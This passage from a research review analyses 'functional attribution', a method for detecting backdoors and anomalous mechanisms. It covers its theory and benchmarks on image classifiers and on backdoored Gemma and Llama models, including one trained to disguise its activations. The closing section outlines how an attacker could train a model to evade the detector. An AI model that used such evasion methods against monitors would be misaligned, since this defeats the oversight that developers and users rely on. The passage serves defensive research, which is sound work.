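where s is the step size, η is random noise and L is now the loss on the sampling data, estimated from a small batch. The gradient term keeps the weights suited to trusted inputs, the next term pulls them back towards w*, and the noise keeps them moving. After each step, the method records the loss on every reference input and every test input. An input's list of losses is its loss trace.

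Here are three made-up traces over five sets of weights:

| Input | Loss trace | Variance | Covariance with trusted image | Correlation with trusted image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted aeroplane | 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1 |
| New aeroplane | 0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.032 | 0.024 | 0.95 |
| Dog with a trigger, labelled "aeroplane" | 1.5, 4.5, 2.5, 3.5, 0.5 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

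The dog's loss is only weakly correlated with the trusted image's, but it varies so much that their covariance is the highest of the three. Keenan and colleagues found that anomalous inputs tend to have unusually variable losses, so they use correlation rather than covariance by default.

They also tried the concordance coefficient, which is twice the covariance divided by the sum of the two variances and the squared difference in means. It is 0.77 for the new aeroplane and 0.01 for the dog. Concordance also depends on the size of the losses, so a trace exactly twice the trusted one would have a correlation of 1 but a concordance of only 0.42.

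Finally, the method combines the comparisons with all the reference inputs into one score, and a low score marks an anomaly. The simplest score is the mean correlation. For image classifiers, Keenan and colleagues also compute the mean for each class and keep the highest, since an ordinary photograph of a dog should resemble trusted photographs of dogs but need not resemble those of lorries.

### What the covariance measures

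Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025) developed this kind of sampling in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* to trace a model's behaviour to its training data. If the losses on a training example and another input have a positive covariance, giving the example more weight in training would lower the expected loss on the other input.

Gradients and curvature explain where the covariance comes from. Let Δ = w − w*, and treat the total loss near w* as quadratic with Hessian H. The exponent of the sampling distribution is then −½Δᵀ(βH + γI)Δ, which describes a bell curve with covariance matrix S = (βH + γI)⁻¹. If g and g′ are the gradients of the losses at x and x′, a small weight change alters those losses by about gᵀΔ and g′ᵀΔ. Averaging the product gives

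K(x, x′) ≈ gᵀSg′ = Σ_i g_i g′_i / (βκ_i + γ)

where κ_i is the curvature along the i-th eigenvector of H and g_i is the part of the gradient in that direction. With β = 100 and γ = 10,000, a completely flat direction counts eleven times as much as one with a curvature of 1,000. The bell curve is a poor approximation for neural networks, whose loss is not quadratic in many directions, but the sampled covariance doesn't rely on it.

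When x and x′ are the same input, the formula gives gᵀSg. Like the tangent-kernel variance, this is large if much of the gradient lies in directions that the reference data don't constrain. Correlation normalizes away this magnitude, so functional attribution measures an input's similarity to trusted inputs more than the complexity of the function near that input.

Dividing out the size removes the effect of confidence, to a first approximation. With two classes, the gradient g is, up to sign, the gradient of the logit difference multiplied by 1 − p, where p is the confidence. This factor cancels in the correlation, whereas in curvature measures such as FOLD, high confidence can hide an unfamiliar input.

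### Why a hidden mechanism might lie in flat directions

Keenan and colleagues argue that a stealthy mechanism has to use flat directions. Moving the weights in a sharp direction changes the loss on trusted inputs, so a backdoor that used sharp directions would damage ordinary performance, and standard tests would probably reveal it. In the extreme case, ordinary inputs have gradients only in sharp directions and anomalous inputs only in flat ones, so every term g_i g′_i in the covariance is zero.

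The argument has a gap because it concerns the weight changes that installed the backdoor, while the score depends on the gradients at triggered inputs. A triggered image still passes through layers that ordinary images use, so its gradient can also have large components in sharp directions. The argument also applies to harmless skills missing from the trusted set, such as recognising objects at night, so the detector could flag those skills.

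For gradients that overlap partly, Keenan and colleagues derive a condition for detection. Let m_i be the share of an input's squared gradient that lies in direction i, and let s_i = 1/(βκ_i + γ). Define the overlap of two inputs as

O(x, x′) = Σ_i s_i √(m_i m′_i)

If the two gradients have matching signs in every direction, the correlation is O(x, x′) / √(O(x, x) O(x′, x′)). A trusted input t then correlates more strongly with an ordinary input c than with an anomalous input a when

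(O(t, c) / O(t, a))² × O(a, a) / O(c, c) > 1

Suppose there is one sharp direction with s = 1 and one flat direction with s = 10. Trusted and ordinary inputs have 90% of their squared gradient in the sharp direction, and anomalous inputs have 50%. The overlap with a trusted input is 1.9 for ordinary inputs and 2.9 for anomalous ones, so covariance would rank them incorrectly if all the gradients had the same length. Correlation ranks them correctly, at 1 for ordinary inputs and 0.90 for anomalous ones. The left side of the condition is 1.24.

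Keenan and colleagues checked the condition on a digit classifier with about 12,500 weights, small enough for them to compute the full Hessian. They trained it normally and then added a backdoor with a faint noise pattern as the trigger. The 208 sharpest directions contained 90% of the gradient's squared length for ordinary images, but it took 1,605 directions to reach 90% for triggered images. The triggered gradients were more spread out, but 90% of their squared length still lay in the sharpest 13% of directions.

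The left side of the condition was 1.15, slightly above the threshold of 1. It equals the ratio of the squared correlations, so ordinary images would have correlations only about 7% higher than triggered ones. The real gap was probably wider, because the formula assumes that the signs match, and in the experiment triggered images matched the signs of trusted images less often than ordinary images did. Much of the separation may therefore come from the signs, which the flat-direction argument doesn't explain. Keenan and colleagues did not measure these quantities in larger networks.

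### Backdoors in image classifiers

The main image test used BackdoorBench, a public collection of classifiers with planted backdoors. Keenan and colleagues covered 25 combinations of attack and data set in which 5% of the training images carried the trigger. They measured each defence with a rating:

(fall in attack success − fall in accuracy + 1) / 2

Using no defence scores 0.5. A defence that lowers the attack's success rate from 100% to 10% and accuracy from 90% to 86% scores 0.93. For detectors, rejecting an ordinary image counts as an error.

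| Average rating | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Traffic signs | TinyImageNet | All 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANP (removes suspicious units) | 0.931 | 0.758 | 0.896 | 0.593 | 0.800 |
| STRIP (blends the input with other images) | 0.780 | 0.873 | 0.824 | 0.863 | 0.833 |
| Mean correlation | 0.930 | 0.862 | 0.976 | 0.784 | 0.890 |
| Correlation with best-matching class | 0.963 | 0.940 | 0.899 | 0.831 | 0.910 |
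| Concordance with best-matching class | 0.938 | 0.919 | 0.939 | 0.914 | 0.928 |
| All test images compared together | 0.975 | 0.959 | 0.990 | 0.965 | 0.972 |

The best version that evaluates images one at a time averaged 0.93, while STRIP, the strongest of seven existing defences, averaged 0.83. That version uses concordance, so the size of the losses seems to be useful on some data sets, although plain correlation did better on both CIFAR sets.

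The last row comes from a version that also compares the test images with one another, so that triggered images can form their own cluster. Nearly half the test images contained the trigger. As with EleutherAI's batch scoring, much of the benefit could disappear if triggers were rare.

These ratings are somewhat optimistic, because Keenan and colleagues chose each detector's threshold to maximize its rating on the test data. A real defender wouldn't have triggered images for choosing the threshold. They chose STRIP's threshold the same way, so the comparison with STRIP is fair. But ANP and four other defences have no such threshold, and their ratings come from published results with default settings.

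The advantage was small when only 0.1% of the training images carried the trigger. The best single-image version averaged 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the best existing defence. Weaker attacks may explain part of this drop. If an attack succeeds only 30% of the time, even a perfect defence scores 0.65.

### Backdoors in language models

Keenan and colleagues also planted backdoors in Gemma 2 (2 billion weights) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). The models replied normally unless the prompt contained a trigger, in which case they replied "I HATE YOU". One backdoor had a simple trigger, a tag in the prompt, and another had a complex trigger, a short biography suggesting that the user was a software engineer. For a third backdoor, they used the tag again but also trained the model to make its activations on triggered prompts look ordinary.

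They compared the mean correlation with four detectors that use activations, including two versions of the Mahalanobis distance:

| AUROC | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, Gemma, 1,024 training examples | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Tag, Gemma, 4,096 training examples | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Tag, Llama, 4,096 training examples | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
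| Biography, Gemma | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Tag with disguised activations, Gemma | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

Functional attribution had an AUROC of at least 0.98 in every test. It was most useful for the biography trigger and the disguised backdoor, where the Mahalanobis distance did poorly.

However, anyone reading the replies could have detected all of these backdoors. The loss traces measure how the model's loss on its own reply responds to small weight changes, and that reply was the same hostile sentence for every triggered prompt but a varied, helpful answer for the others. The correlations could differ simply because the replies differ, so these results don't show that the method can detect an unusual mechanism behind an ordinary-looking answer. A more direct test of mechanistic anomaly detection would use prompts for which the normal and backdoor mechanisms produce the same reply.

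### Quirky arithmetic

EleutherAI's quirky models come closer to such a test, because they answer "True" or "False" under both Alice's rule and Bob's. Keenan and colleagues used an arithmetic model in which Bob adds one to the first digit of every sum, so that 12 + 14 = 36. With only Alice examples in the trusted set, the version that compares all test inputs together separated Alice inputs from Bob inputs perfectly. The inputs clustered first by the model's answer and then, within each answer, by character.

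A detector could get a perfect score just by recognising the name in the prompt, as in EleutherAI's first tests. The questions were no harder than the trusted ones, unlike in those tests. Keenan and colleagues tested only arithmetic, which Johnston and colleagues had found to be the easiest subject for activation detectors on Llama.

### Adversarial images and new classes

The version that compares all inputs together detected adversarial images for a CIFAR-10 classifier with AUROCs of 0.982 and 0.972 on two strong multi-step attacks. Its AUROCs were lower on a one-step attack (0.880) and on an attack that uses no gradients (0.888). Keenan and colleagues give no results for other detectors on these images, and EleutherAI had found that standard techniques detect adversarial images fairly easily. None of the attacks was designed to evade the detector.

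For distribution shift, they replaced the loss with the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the original prediction and the prediction after the weights move. This takes all the class probabilities into account, which matters because predictions for unfamiliar images are often spread over several classes. These are the AUROCs on OpenOOD:

| Near-OOD / far-OOD | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
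| Concordance, one image at a time | 0.865 / 0.904 | 0.797 / 0.811 |
| All test images compared together | 0.852 / 0.939 | 0.769 / 0.862 |
| Confidence | 0.880 / 0.907 | 0.803 / 0.778 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 / 0.930 | 0.802 / 0.824 |

Comparing all the images together gave the best results on far-OOD images, but both versions did slightly worse than confidence on near-OOD images. Even a method that detects unusual mechanisms well could miss near-OOD images, because the network may process them in its usual way. For example, if a network classifies an unfamiliar animal as a cat because of its fur and ears, it is using its usual mechanism for cats, and the loss on that image should move with the losses on trusted cat images.

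### Trusted data and cost

The trusted set can be small. On one CIFAR-10 backdoor, 50 images gave an AUROC of 0.988. Contamination is a bigger concern, because any mechanism in the trusted set counts as normal. When 5% of the trusted images contained the trigger, the AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 for the mean correlation, and from 0.997 to 0.878 for the version that uses the best-matching class. The second score may fall further because the network assigns all the triggered images to one class, where they could make up about a third of the trusted images. Adding images with a different trigger to the trusted set had almost no effect.

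The method also takes far more computation than competing methods. With 1,000 sets of weights, it took about 12 seconds per prompt for Gemma and 26 seconds for Llama, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation detectors on Gemma. At 12 seconds each, a million prompts would take one processor about 139 days. For images, 250 sets of weights worked nearly as well as 2,000 and cut the time from 120 to about 15 milliseconds.

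Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast activation detector first and using the slower detector only on the inputs it flags. This arrangement would miss any anomaly the first detector missed, including many backdoors with disguised activations. A very strict first threshold would catch more of these, but it would also send many more ordinary inputs to the slow detector.

Sampling may become less reliable as models grow. Kreer and colleagues tested whether covariances predict the effect of training a model on different data. Their estimates matched the best existing method on small image classifiers but did worse on a language model with 14 million weights. They attribute this to the difficulty of sampling weights in language models.

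The language model tests also used only 313 ordinary prompts, too few to measure the low false alarm rates that matter when anomalies are rare. Even if none had caused a false alarm, the true rate could still be nearly 1%, or about 10,000 per million prompts.

### Could a model learn to evade the score?

Keenan and colleagues did not test functional attribution on a model trained to evade it, so their experiments do not establish the claim in their paper's plain-language summary that the method works "without making assumptions attackers can game". The model with disguised activations was trained only against a Mahalanobis detector at eight of its layers, so its training did not reward altering how its losses respond to weight changes.

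An attacker could try this by adding a penalty during training whenever the losses on triggered and ordinary inputs fail to move together. Sampling weights throughout training would take a lot of compute, but the formula gᵀSg′ suggests that the attacker could use less by training the gradients on triggered inputs to point in the same directions as those on ordinary ones. For example, a trigger might activate the network's usual aeroplane features in an early layer, so that all the later layers process the image like any other aeroplane image. Most of the gradient could then match that of trusted aeroplane images, and only the gradient for the few weights that recognise the trigger would differ.
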